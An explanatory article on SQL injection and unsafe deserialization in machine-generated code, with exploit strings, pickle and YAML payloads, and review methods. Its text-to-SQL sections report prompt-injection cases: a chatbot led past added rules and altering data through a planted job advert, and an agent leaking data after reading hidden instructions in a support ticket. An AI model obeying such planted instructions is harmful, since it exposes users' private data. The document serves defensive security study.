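# SQL Injection and Unsafe Deserialization in Machine-Generated Code

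## The basics of SQL injection, deserialization and code models

SQL injection and unsafe deserialization are security flaws in programs. In SQL injection, text typed by an outsider becomes part of a database command and changes what the command does. In unsafe deserialization, a program loads a file or message with a function that lets the contents decide what code runs. Programmers have known about both flaws for about two decades and the usual fixes are short, yet language models still write code with both.

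Security staff often refer to these flaws by their numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software and hardware weakness types that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. SQL injection is CWE-89, and deserialization of untrusted data is CWE-502.

### Database queries

Programs usually store records in a database, as tables of rows and columns. A shop might have a table named `items`, with one row per item and columns for the item's name and owner. To get rows out, the program sends the database a query, a piece of text in a language named SQL. The query `SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = 'wiley'` returns every row whose owner is "wiley". The words in capitals belong to the command, and the part in quotation marks is a value.

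Values tend to come from somewhere else, such as a search box, so the program has to combine a fixed command with a value that changes. The obvious way to do this in Python is to paste the value into the text:

```python
query = f"SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '{user}' AND itemname = '{name}'"
rows = cur.execute(query).fetchall()
```

(The `f` makes Python replace each name in braces with its value, and `cur` is the object that sends queries to the database.) This works for an item name like "lamp". MITRE's *CWE-89* entry has nearly the same query in another language, and a user named wiley who types `name' OR 'a'='a` as the item name. The first quotation mark in that string closes the value early. The database reads the rest as part of the command, and because 'a' always equals 'a', wiley gets every row in the table, whoever owns it.

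The safe counterpart is a parameterised query:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?"
rows = cur.execute(query, (user, name)).fetchall()
```

The text of this query never changes. The question marks are placeholders, and the program passes the values separately, so the database searches for an item with the exact name `name' OR 'a'='a` and finds none. According to the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, a database that receives queries this way "will always distinguish between code and data", whatever the user types.

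An attacker who gets SQL into a query can read, change or delete records, log in as somebody else without a password and, on some systems, run commands on the database machine.

### Saving and loading objects

A running program keeps its data in memory as objects, such as a list or a customer's settings. These objects are lost when the program stops, and a program on another computer cannot access them. Serialization turns an object into a sequence of bytes that the program can write to a file or send over a network. Deserialization rebuilds the object from those bytes.

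Python comes with a serialization tool, `pickle`, whose great convenience is its range. It can save almost anything, including objects of types that the programmer invented. To rebuild such objects, though, the loader has to follow directions in the file about what to create and which functions to call. The manual page for Python's *pickle* therefore begins with a warning: someone can construct a pickle that executes arbitrary code while it loads, so programmers should unpickle only data they trust. Here is a web application that ignores the warning:

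```python
data = request.get_data()       # bytes that a visitor sent to the website
settings = pickle.loads(data)
```

And here is the safe counterpart:

```python
data = request.get_data()
settings = json.loads(data)
```

JSON is a text format for plain values such as text, numbers, lists and mappings. `json.loads` is a safe loader, meaning one that builds only plain values or values of approved types. If a web application uses `pickle` instead, whoever sends the bytes may be able to run any command that the application can run.

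CodeQL is GitHub's tool for finding flaws in source code, and its *Deserialization of user-controlled data* recommends the same switch to JSON. It adds that a lot of code may run before the loading function returns, so inspecting the loaded object afterwards is too late. The drawback is that JSON cannot hold the programmer's own types by default, so someone has to write code that converts them to plain values and back.

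### Data read as instructions

A program that builds a database query from user input and one that unpickles a saved game can make the same mistake, which is to let data be read as instructions. Each passes a mixture of the two to a component that acts on instructions (the database engine or the unpickler), and that component cannot distinguish the programmer's parts from a stranger's. MITRE describes the SQL case as inputs being "interpreted as SQL instead of ordinary user data". The fix in both cases is to pass data through a channel where it cannot be treated as instructions. Placeholders do this for queries, and a plain format with a safe loader does it for files.

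SQL injection and unsafe deserialization mix data with instructions in different places, so a reviewer has to inspect different things. With SQL, the programmer's own code does the mixing. The database would accept the same query written safely with placeholders, so the reviewer checks how the program builds the query text. With `pickle`, the mixing is part of the file format, and `pickle.loads(data)` has no placeholder version. The programmer has to choose another loader, restrict what `pickle` can build, or make sure that no outsider can supply or alter the file. The reviewer therefore checks which loading function the program calls and where the data comes from.

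Neither flaw does any harm until an attacker controls the data, so it matters where the data comes from. Untrusted input is data that someone outside the program can choose. Form fields and uploaded files are clear examples, but people tend to miss others. One of MITRE's examples of SQL injection is a web page that takes a message number from a cookie (a small piece of data that a website stores in the visitor's browser) and pastes it into a query. Visitors can easily change cookies in their own browsers, though the programmer may have assumed that attackers could not. MITRE's *CWE-502* lists a real case in which a crafted object inside a model file led to code execution on a platform for managing AI models. A model file comes from whoever uploaded it, but a programmer can easily think of it as part of the program.

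### Weakness, vulnerability, exploit

A weakness is a type of mistake, which MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines more carefully as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is an instance of the mistake in a particular program that an attacker can use to do damage. An exploit is what the attacker uses to do it, such as a string, a file or a script.

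Suppose an analyst uses the pasted query above in a script that she runs on her own laptop, with item names she typed herself. The script has a weakness, CWE-89, but no real vulnerability, since only she could attack it. If a colleague later puts the same two lines behind a public search box, the website has a vulnerability, and `name' OR 'a'='a` is an exploit for it.

CWE numbers identify types of mistake, while a vulnerability in a specific product gets an identifier from a different list, CVE, once it becomes public, according to OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*. People often use the terms more loosely. The same glossary page describes each CWE as a type of "vulnerability", and researchers who test code models routinely call a single function "vulnerable" even if no program calls it yet. The distinction between a weakness and a vulnerability matters for generated code because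 a model often writes a function with no program around it, so whether a flaw in the function can hurt anybody depends on what people later connect to it.

### Older than the models

SQL injection and unsafe deserialization both predate AI-generated code. The CWE entry for deserialization dates from July 2006. In 2008, according to MITRE, attackers compromised a large number of web servers with a single SQL injection string that worked against many different programs. The manual for Python 3.1, released in 2009, already included a warning never to unpickle data from an untrusted or unauthenticated source. GitHub's Copilot, the assistant that brought code models to a wide public, was released as a preview in 2021.

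People also continue to write both flaws despite prominent warnings. In August 2015, a learner on a Python mailing list quoted the manual's advice against assembling queries with string operations and admitted that he would have made this mistake (Stepp (2015), in *SQLite, Python and SQL injection attacks*). Python's maintainers have since made the advice blunter. Aasland, Gerlach and Melotti (2022), in *Extract placeholders howto from sqlite3 tutorial*, changed the manual to tell readers always to use placeholders, and that sentence is now in the introductory tutorial on Python's *sqlite3* page. Many beginners still think first of pasting values into the query, because that is how they build every other piece of text.

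*CWEval* (Peng, Cui et al., 2025) cites earlier evidence that models produce insecure code especially often where human developers are prone to the same mistakes.

### How a code model writes a function

A code model is a language model that people use to write source code. The user supplies a prompt, which can be a request in English, the beginning of a file, or both. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software around it picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the text. This repeats until the function is complete.

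If the text so far ends with `cur.execute(`, likely continuations include a safe query with question-mark placeholders and an unsafe f-string containing the user's input. No step in the generation process checks whether a line is safe. The model writes the safe call when its training and the prompt make that call more likely. Many recent models generate reasoning before the code, and that reasoning may cover possible attacks, but the model also generates it token by token.

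Code models learn these probabilities from examples, which *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes as mostly public, open-source code that people wrote. One such collection, The Stack, began as 6 terabytes of source files in 358 programming languages. Public code varies in quality, and models learn both secure and insecure habits from it, according to the background section of *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026).

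Code models choose partly at random among likely tokens, so the same prompt can produce a parameterised query on one run and a query with user input pasted into it on the next. A single safe answer is therefore weak evidence that a model writes safe code. For this reason, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, collected 100 programs from each of 32 models for each of 119 tasks, or 380,800 programs in total.

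Early code models worked as autocomplete, suggesting the rest of a line as the programmer typed. *The End of Code Review* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language model running in a loop, where it can read and write files, execute commands, run tests and consult documentation until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Two examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, which runs in the programmer's terminal, and OpenAI's Codex.

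This difference can help or harm security. An agent can open the rest of the project, find that every other query uses placeholders, and do the same. If the existing queries have values pasted into them, it can copy that pattern too. It can also run its code and fix its own errors, provided that something in the loop shows it an error.

### Why code that passes its tests can still be insecure

Functional tests often miss SQL injection because they run a program on ordinary input and compare the result with the expected one. Both versions of the item search return the same row for the user "wiley" and the item "lamp", so an agent that wrote the version that pastes input into the query sees its tests pass and stops.

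A tester might find the flaw in the query by accident. MITRE mentions the surname O'Reilly, a valid name that contains an apostrophe. In the version that pastes the name into the query, the apostrophe closes the value early and the query fails. Ordinary tests won't expose the flaw in the `pickle` loader, because every harmless file loads correctly.

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring models, around this situation. It has 119 tasks covering 31 CWE types in five programming languages. For each task, they wrote one secure solution and at least one insecure solution that passes all the functional tests but fails at least one security test. They never mention security in the task descriptions because they reasoned that the riskiest user is one who isn't thinking about it. Santos de Moura and colleagues reused these tasks to test 32 models. In every family of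 models, the newest release wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest one tested, but some working code from each family still failed the security tests.

Like a functional test, a security test runs the generated program, but it uses an attack input and checks whether the program behaves insecurely. For SQL injection, Peng and colleagues check what happened to the data in the database. For a file loader, a tester could supply a pickle that creates a harmless marker file and then check whether the file exists. A failed test is strong evidence of a vulnerability because the attack worked, while a pass is weaker evidence of security because it covers only the attacks the tester thought to try.

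Static analysis instead looks for flaws in source code without running it. Typically the tool builds a model of how data move through the program and searches for a path from a source, where outside data enter, to a sink, where they could do harm. A call to `pickle.loads` on the contents of a web request is such a path, and CodeQL has a rule for it. Static analysis needs no attack input or working database, so a team can apply it to every change that a model or a person proposes, but a rule recognises only the patterns its writer described. Peng and colleagues show this with a CodeQL rule for a different weakness, careless checks on web addresses. The rule caught two insecure versions of a function, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one.

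## How to check generated database code for SQL injection

Suppose that someone asks a code model for a function that finds a user by name. The program uses Python and SQLite, a small database that runs inside the program itself. The `users` table has three rows:

| id | username | role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | alice | admin |
| 2 | bob | member |
| 3 | o'brien | member |

The model might return this:

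```python
def find_user(cur, name):
    query = f"SELECT id, username, role FROM users WHERE username = '{name}'"
    return cur.execute(query).fetchall()
```

When a visitor searches for `bob`, Python builds the query below and the database returns one row:

```
SELECT id, username, role FROM users WHERE username = 'bob'

(2, 'bob', 'member')
```

When the visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a`, the same function produces this:

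```
SELECT id, username, role FROM users WHERE username = 'x' OR 'a'='a'

(1, 'alice', 'admin')
(2, 'bob', 'member')
(3, "o'brien", 'member')
```

The always-true condition matches every row, as in the shop's item search. The visitor left off the last quotation mark because the function supplies it.

A login function is open to a shorter attack. If its query continues with `AND password = '{password}'`, an attacker can enter `alice' --` as the name. Two dashes start a comment in SQL, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the password check, and returns alice's row.

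Here is the parameterised version of the search:

```python
def find_user(cur, name):
    query = "SELECT id, username, role FROM users WHERE username = ?"
    return cur.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

| Input | Pasted into the text | Parameterised |
|---|---|---|
| `bob` | row 2 | row 2 |
| `x' OR 'a'='a` | rows 1, 2 and 3 | no rows |
| `o'brien` | syntax error | row 3 |

A quick test is to search for `o'brien`. If the search causes a database error, the function almost certainly pastes its input into the query.

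### What the driver sends

A driver is the library that sends a program's queries to a database. PostgreSQL, a widely used database server, can receive a query in two ways, and the difference between them shows why parameterised queries resist injection. In the simple one, the driver sends a single string, which the server parses and runs immediately. The server cannot distinguish the text a programmer wrote from the text a visitor supplied.

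The other way splits the work into steps, which PostgreSQL's *Message Flow* sets out in detail:

1. The driver sends a Parse message with the query text, in which `$1` marks the gap: `SELECT id, username, role FROM users WHERE username = $1`. The server works out the grammar and ends up with one comparison, between the column `username` and a value still to come.
2. The driver sends a Bind message with the value, `x' OR 'a'='a`. The server attaches it to `$1`.
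3. The driver sends an Execute message, and the server runs the query.

The server parses the query before the value arrives, so quotation marks in the value can't end a string in the SQL. The server usually chooses the execution plan at the Bind step, so the value can affect how fast the query runs but not its logic.

A Parse message can contain only one SQL statement, but a simple query can contain several, separated by semicolons. An input such as `x'; DROP TABLE users; --` can therefore delete a table when it is sent as part of a simple query.

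SQLite has no server, but its library also compiles the query text first and then binds the values to the compiled query.

Some drivers or statements need the value inside the SQL text. Psycopg, the usual Python driver for PostgreSQL, passes a value as a server-side parameter, or quotes and escapes it where the client has to do the binding (Varrazzo, 2025, *Psycopg 3.3 released*). Escaping means rewriting special characters so that the database reads them as ordinary ones, for instance by doubling each quotation mark. The application code looks the same in both cases, so a reviewer can usually leave any escaping to the driver and check that the program passes the values separately from the SQL text.

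### The forms it takes in generated code

Most generated queries that a reviewer reads will be safe. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) compared models with human answers on Stack Overflow and found that the models almost always parameterised their queries. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) were able to remove SQL injection with every method they tried. Unsafe queries still turn up, and they can look and behave much like safe ones. In a SQL injection task from *A.S.E* (2025), a benchmark of changes to whole projects, one model wrote a parameterised query, another wrote a working query that still joined the input to the query text, and a third wrote a patch that did not fit the project.

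Python has four common ways to paste a value into a string, and all four are unsafe here:

```python
cur.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '{name}'")
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '" + name + "'")
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '%s'" % name)
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '{}'".format(name))
```

The percent form needs the closest reading, because Psycopg uses `%s` as its placeholder. These two lines differ by one punctuation mark:

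```python
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = %s" % (name,))   # unsafe
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = %s", (name,))    # safe
```

With the percent sign, Python merges the name into the query text before the driver gets it, whereas the comma passes the text and the name to the driver as two arguments.

In JavaScript programs that run on Node, the usual culprit is the template literal, a string in backticks that fills in anything written as `${...}`:

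```javascript
client.query(`SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '${name}'`)     // unsafe
client.query("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = $1", [name])    // safe
```

Java has a separate class for each style. `Statement` runs a finished string, and `PreparedStatement` takes placeholders:

```java
Statement st = conn.createStatement();                              // unsafe
st.executeQuery("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '" + name + "'");

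PreparedStatement ps = conn.prepareStatement(                       // safe
    "SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = ?");
ps.setString(1, name);
ps.executeQuery();
```

Many programs use an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that maps a program's objects to database tables and writes most of the SQL. Such libraries parameterise by default, according to HackerDNA's *SQL Injection Prevention* (2026), a guide from a security training site, but they also have a method for raw SQL, for queries that the library cannot express. In SQLAlchemy, a Python ORM, that method is `text()`:

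```python
session.execute(text(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '{name}'"))    # unsafe
session.execute(text("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = :name"),        # safe
                {"name": name})
```

The guide focuses most on the one raw query written for a report. OWASP gives examples of the same mistake and fix in the query language of Hibernate, a Java ORM.

One safe form is easy to mistake for an unsafe one. Python 3.14 introduced template strings, which look like f-strings but begin with `t`, and Psycopg has accepted them since version 3.3:

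```python
conn.execute(t"SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = {name}")   # safe
conn.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = {name}")   # unsafe
```

An f-string and a t-string differ only by their prefix letter, but Python turns the f-string into a finished string before Psycopg receives it. Psycopg's *Template string queries* explains that a t-string reaches Psycopg with its fixed text and values still separate, so the driver can bind the values properly.

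### Tracing a value to its source

A reviewer can check any of these forms by working backwards from the database:

1. Find every call that sends SQL. In Python that usually means `execute`, `executemany` and `executescript`, in Node `query`, and in Java `executeQuery`, `executeUpdate` and `prepareStatement`. In an ORM, search for the raw-SQL methods too.
2. Look at the query text that reaches the call. For each part that varies, follow the variable back through assignments, function arguments and other files until you reach either a constant in the source code or something from outside the program.
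3. Decide whether an outsider can set it. Form fields, web addresses, cookies, uploaded files and replies from other services all count, and so do database rows that users wrote earlier.

If the text is a fixed string and every value travels in a separate argument, step 2 has nothing to trace.

The trail can be long, as it was for a flaw in Supabase Studio, the web dashboard of the PostgreSQL host Supabase. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw in April 2026 by reading the code, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SXD0NN2P*. The trail ends at a call that sends SQL text to an address that runs it. A function builds part of that text, the row filter, by joining strings together. The filter value comes from the `?filter=` part of the page's web address and passes through three other functions, none of which checks it, before reaching the one that joins the strings.

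An outsider can set the address in the victim's browser by sending the victim a link. Studio ran the query as soon as the page opened, with the dashboard's high privileges, so clicking the link would have been enough to trigger the attack. The attacker needed only the project's identifier and an easily guessed table number. Anthropic had not reproduced the attack on a running system when it filed the report, and a fix came out in May.

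The developers' function `filterLiteral()` escaped filters, except lists. It returned any text that began with `ARRAY[` and ended with `]` unchanged, so an attacker could put whole SQL commands between the brackets.

### Names, sort orders, lists and patterns

A placeholder can stand for a value but not for a table name, a column name or a sort direction, because the database has to know the tables and columns when it parses the query, before any value arrives.

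`SELECT * FROM ?` fails with a syntax error, which at least somebody will notice. `ORDER BY ?` is more awkward because SQLite accepts it. If the program binds the text `username`, the database sorts every row by that same piece of text, and the order does not change. The tempting repair is to paste the column name in:

```python
cur.execute(f"SELECT id, username FROM users ORDER BY {sort}")
```

If `sort` comes from the web address, this code is vulnerable to SQL injection. An attacker can supply an expression that sorts the rows one way if alice is an admin and another way if she isn't, then tell from the order whether she is.

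The fix is an allow-list, a fixed set of permitted choices in the program:

```python
COLUMNS = {"name": "username", "joined": "id"}
column = COLUMNS.get(sort, "username")
direction = "DESC" if newest_first else "ASC"
cur.execute(f"SELECT id, username FROM users ORDER BY {column} {direction}")
```

This is still an f-string inside an `execute` call, but only text the programmer wrote can enter the query. The visitor's input just selects an entry. OWASP recommends this kind of mapping, and regards letting users choose table names as a symptom of poor design.

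The alternative is to use the driver's identifier quoting. In Psycopg, a programmer writes `sql.Identifier(table)`, or `{table:i}` in a template string, and the driver puts the name in double quotes and escapes it, so the database always reads it as one name. This stops the injection but doesn't limit which name an outsider can pick. Someone who can sort users by any column can sort them by password hash and learn something from the order. The allow-list is therefore better when the choice comes from outside.

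Column names caused a much-reported breach in 2026. CodeWall, a company that sells automated security testing, pointed its attacking agent at Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. One part of the site, which needed no login, saved users' searches to the database. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the program parameterised the values but pasted the field names of the incoming JSON straight into the SQL. In Python, the same mistake looks like this:

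```python
columns = ", ".join(body.keys())
marks = ", ".join("?" for _ in body)
cur.execute(f"INSERT INTO searches ({columns}) VALUES ({marks})", list(body.values()))
```

A reviewer who checks only for placeholders will pass this function. CodeWall's agent noticed that error messages repeated the field names it had sent, and it used those messages to work out the query's structure in fifteen attempts. CodeWall reports gaining full read and write access within two hours and says OWASP's scanner ZAP missed the flaw. According to CodeWall's timeline, McKinsey fixed the flaw the day after CodeWall reported it.

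Lists are easier. A query that looks up several users needs one placeholder for each, and the program can generate them:

```python
marks = ", ".join("?" for _ in ids)
cur.execute(f"SELECT id, username FROM users WHERE id IN ({marks})", ids)
```

An f-string that adds only question-mark placeholders to a query for a list of ids is safe, because outsiders can affect only the number of placeholders. Joining the ids themselves into the query text is unsafe. PostgreSQL also accepts a whole list as a single value, so a Psycopg query can use `WHERE id = ANY(%s)` instead of generating a placeholder for each id.

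`LIKE` searches for a pattern, in which `%` matches any run of characters. Generated code sometimes has `LIKE '%?%'`, which fails because a question mark inside quotation marks is ordinary text. The wildcards belong in the value:

```python
cur.execute("SELECT id, username FROM users WHERE username LIKE ?", (f"%{name}%",))
```

The f-string here builds the value, not the query text. A visitor who types `%` will match every user, because the database still treats `%` as a wildcard. This isn't SQL injection, since the query's structure doesn't change, but it matters if the program relies on the pattern to limit what a visitor may see. In that case, the program should also escape the wildcards in the value.

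### Code that only looks protected, and code that only looks dangerous

A placeholder protects only the value that goes through it. This query has one, and is still open to attack:

```python
query = f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '{name}' AND role = ?"
cur.execute(query, (role,))
```

The name is already in the query text when the database parses it. The Java equivalent is a `prepareStatement` call on a string that was already concatenated, which looks safe because the class name is correct.

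Quotation marks around a placeholder can also be unsafe, and Psycopg's *Passing parameters to SQL queries* lists `'%s'` among its wrong examples. A driver that binds values on the server will probably produce an error, but one that inserts the values itself, as the older Psycopg 2 does, can allow an injection. For example, if the input is `OR 1=1 --`, the driver quotes it as `'OR 1=1 --'`, and the quotation marks already in the query turn that into `''OR 1=1 --''`. PostgreSQL parses this as an empty string, then a condition that is always true, then a comment.

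Escaping functions deserve suspicion whoever wrote them. GÉANT's *Injection Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, from the organisation behind Europe's research network, describes models that call functions such as `escapeSQL()` that do not exist. A missing function stops the program the first time it runs, so the mistake is easy to find. A coding agent may then write the function itself, though, and its version might be this:

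```python
def escape_sql(value):
    return value.replace("'", "''")

cur.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = {escape_sql(user_id)}")
```

Doubling the quotation marks protects a quoted string in SQLite, but the `id` in this query is unquoted, so an attacker doesn't need a quotation mark. *SeQLean* (2026), which models SQL queries in the proof checker Lean, uses the input `7 OR 1=1`. It contains no quotation mark, so the function returns it unchanged and the query returns every user. Converting the input with `int(user_id)` would be safe because the result can only be a number, but a placeholder is simpler. OWASP strongly discourages escaping as a defence, partly because the rules differ between databases.

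Data from the program's own database can be untrusted input too. Suppose a visitor registers with the username `x' OR 'a'='a`. The registration code uses a placeholder, so the database stores the name exactly as typed and nothing goes wrong. Later, another function reads it back:

```python
cur.execute("SELECT username FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))
name = cur.fetchone()[0]
cur.execute(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '{name}'")
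```

The last line returns everybody's orders. This is called second-order injection. A reviewer who traces `name` back to a database row and stops there will miss it, so the next step is to find out who wrote the row. The fix is to use a placeholder in the last query, whoever wrote it.

The opposite error is to report a string that no outsider can touch:

```python
USER_COLUMNS = "id, username, role"
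cur.execute(f"SELECT {USER_COLUMNS} FROM users WHERE username = ?", (name,))
```

The trace ends at a constant in the same file, so this is not a vulnerability, even though a simple search for f-strings in `execute` calls will find it. The verdict is less clear when the varying part is a function argument, as in `def count_rows(cur, table)`. If every caller passes a constant, or nothing calls the function yet, the code has a weakness that becomes a vulnerability as soon as a caller passes a table name from a web request.

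### Queries that a model writes while the program runs

Some programs contain no query text to review. A shop's chatbot takes a customer's question, asks a language model to turn it into SQL, runs the SQL and has the model put the result into a sentence. This is known as text-to-SQL, and its core is two lines:

```python
sql = model.generate(f"Write a SQL query that answers this question: {question}")
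rows = cur.execute(sql).fetchall()
```

The same trace leads from the query text to the model, and from there to the question the customer wrote. Placeholders can't help, because there is no fixed text to put them in. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, lists parameterised queries among the countermeasures, but they work only if the program fixes the query and lets the model supply the values. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) points out that the vulnerability usually comes from the application trusting whatever the model returns, not from the model itself.

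Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, attacked such a chatbot on a mock job site. They built it with LangChain, a library that connects language models to other software, and gave it an unrestricted database connection. The request "Dump all the contents of the users table" returned the users' emails and phone numbers. They then added rules to the model's instructions that forbade such queries, and got around those rules in all 30 runs with GPT-3.5. They also hid an attack in a job advert. When another user asked the chatbot to describe the openings, it read the advert, followed the text in it and changed a third person's email address. GPT-4 resisted this attack but not the simpler ones. Newer models may be harder to fool, but a reviewer should look for a defence that works even when the model writes the attacker's query word for word.

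The database can supply one. Every connection logs in under a role, an account with its own permissions, and a chatbot can have a role of its own:

```sql
CREATE ROLE chatbot LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT SELECT ON products, reviews TO chatbot;
```

This role can read only two tables and can't change anything. It can't read `users`, so the grant also serves as an allow-list of tables. Pedro and colleagues proposed keeping two connections open, one with a read-only role for the chatbot and one for the rest of the application. In their tests, this stopped the attacks that changed or deleted data, including the one in the job advert. With SQLite, the program can open the file with `mode=ro` to make the connection read-only.

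Some programs try to get the same effect with a read-only transaction, which makes the database refuse changes until the transaction ends. pgAdmin, a popular administration tool for PostgreSQL, ran its AI assistant's queries this way. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12045*, a query that began with `COMMIT` ended the transaction, and the database ran whatever came next with the user's full permissions. Datadog Security Labs describes the same vulnerability in a server that connects agents to PostgreSQL. Both programs accepted several statements in one string, which PostgreSQL's Parse message would not have allowed. A role doesn't have this weakness because it applies whatever the query text contains.

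Checking a query's text is weaker still. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* covers a database server for agents that accepted any query starting with `SELECT`, even if a second statement followed. Amazon's server validated queries more carefully but still let through a `COPY ... TO PROGRAM` statement that could run commands on the database machine (AWS's *CVE-2026-87911*, 2026). For a related flaw in that server, AWS calls a dedicated role with minimal privileges the strongest control, because the database then enforces the limit "regardless of what SQL reaches it".

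If the questions are predictable, a stricter allow-list can avoid generated SQL. The programmer writes a dozen parameterised queries, and the model chooses one and fills in the values. Customers can then ask only the questions those queries cover, but the reviewer again has fixed SQL to check.

Neither a read-only role nor a list of tables separates one customer from another. If the chatbot may read `orders`, it may read everybody's orders. PostgreSQL has row-level security for this, which lets a programmer attach a condition to the table itself:

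```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT
  USING (customer = current_user);
```

The database now adds the condition to every query an ordinary role runs, so `SELECT * FROM orders` returns only that role's rows. Each customer needs a separate role for this to work. Many applications instead keep the customer's number in a session setting and compare against that, which is fine for queries written by a programmer but unsafe here, because model-written SQL can change the setting.

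Pedro and colleagues got a similar result outside the database. Their program replaced `users` in each query with `(SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5)`, where 5 is the logged-in customer's ID. This stopped the attacks that read other people's data and took under two milliseconds on average, but the protection depends on the program recognising every way of naming a table.

Models can also learn to decline requests. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tests whether a model writes a query when the user's role allows it and abstains otherwise, but leaves final enforcement to fixed rules.

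One over-privileged role can undo row-level rules. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a 2025 demonstration by the security firm General Analysis, which set up a Supabase database with row-level security and connected it to Cursor, an AI code editor, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. An attacker files a support ticket with instructions for an AI agent hidden in its text. When a developer later asks the agent to list the latest tickets, it reads the instructions, fetches private data and writes it into the ticket, where the attacker can see it. The row-level rules did not stop this because the agent connected under `service_role`, which bypasses them.

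Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that the company had no reports of customers losing data this way. Supabase had already tried wrapping query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, which reduced the risk but did not remove it. It also offers a read-only mode, but still ranks hidden commands as the main concern there because an agent that cannot write to the database can still reveal what it reads. Supabase now advises developers to connect agents only to development databases or anonymised copies, never to live customer data.

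## How to check generated file-loading code for unsafe deserialization

People often ask code models for two functions, one that saves a program's results and one that loads them again. A model might return this:

```python
import pickle

def save_results(results, path):
    with open(path, "wb") as f:
        pickle.dump(results, f)

def load_results(path):
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return pickle.load(f)
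```

`pickle.load` can run code contained in the file it reads, so whether the functions are safe depends on who can write to that file. Reviewers can't find this risk by looking for input pasted into a query, as they can with SQL injection.

### How loading a pickle runs code

A pickle is a list of instructions that Python's unpickler runs. The unpickler keeps intermediate results on a stack, where it adds and removes items at the top. To rebuild the list `[1, 2]`, the unpickler puts an empty list and the two numbers on the stack, then moves the numbers into the list. Other instructions import a function by name and call it.

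A class can add such a call to its pickles by defining a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments that Python should pass to it on loading. For a date, the method returns the class `datetime.date` and a few bytes that encode the day. But Python doesn't require the function to build anything:

```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("hello",))

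data = pickle.dumps(Greeting())
pickle.loads(data)                 # prints: hello
```

`pickle.dumps` runs `__reduce__` and saves the name `print` and the word "hello". `pickle.loads` looks up `print` and calls it with "hello". The saved bytes don't contain the name `Greeting`, so the payload also works in a program that doesn't define that class.

The oldest version of the format is plain text, so a person can write the same payload by hand as `b"cbuiltins\nprint\n(S'hello'\ntR."`, where `\n` is a line break. The unpickler goes through it from left to right:

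| Bytes | What the unpickler does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `cbuiltins\nprint\n` | imports `print` from the module `builtins` | `print` |
| `(` | adds a marker | `print`, marker |
| `S'hello'\n` | adds a string | `print`, marker, `'hello'` |
| `t` | packs everything above the marker into a tuple | `print`, `('hello',)` |
| `R` | calls the function with the tuple as its arguments | `None` |
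| `.` | stops and returns the top of the stack | |

The call to `print` runs before the caller receives its return value, `None`, so it has already happened even if the caller then crashes on that value. Python's manual has the same payload with `os.system`, which runs a command, in place of `print`.

Pickle saves functions by name, without their code, so an attacker can call only what the victim's Python can import. This gives little protection because `os.system` comes with Python.

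A reviewer who wants to look inside a suspicious file has two commands that are easy to confuse:

```
python -m pickletools results.pkl    # lists the instructions without running them
python -m pickle results.pkl         # loads the file, which runs them
```

Some programs have to keep reading old pickles. They can limit what a pickle imports, because the unpickler looks up every function and class through one method, `find_class`, which a programmer can replace:

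```python
class DateUnpickler(pickle.Unpickler):
    def find_class(self, module, name):
        if (module, name) == ("datetime", "date"):
            return super().find_class(module, name)
        raise pickle.UnpicklingError(f"{module}.{name} is forbidden")
```

This unpickler loads plain values and dates and rejects `print`. A reviewer should check that the allow-list contains individual names. A condition such as `if module == "builtins"` looks similar but lets in `eval`, which runs any Python expression in a string.

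### YAML tags and PyYAML's loaders

YAML is a text format that people mostly use for configuration files because it is easy to write by hand. The loader normally guesses a value's type from its appearance, so `font_size: 14` gives a number. The file's writer can also state the type with a tag, as in `font_size: !!int "14"`.

PyYAML, the usual YAML library for Python, adds tags for Python objects. A tag that begins with `!!python/object/apply:` stands for the result of calling a function, so the greeting fits on one line:

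```python
import yaml

text = "!!python/object/apply:builtins.print [hello]"

yaml.load(text, Loader=yaml.UnsafeLoader)    # prints: hello
yaml.load(text, Loader=yaml.FullLoader)      # error since version 5.2
yaml.safe_load(text)                         # error
```

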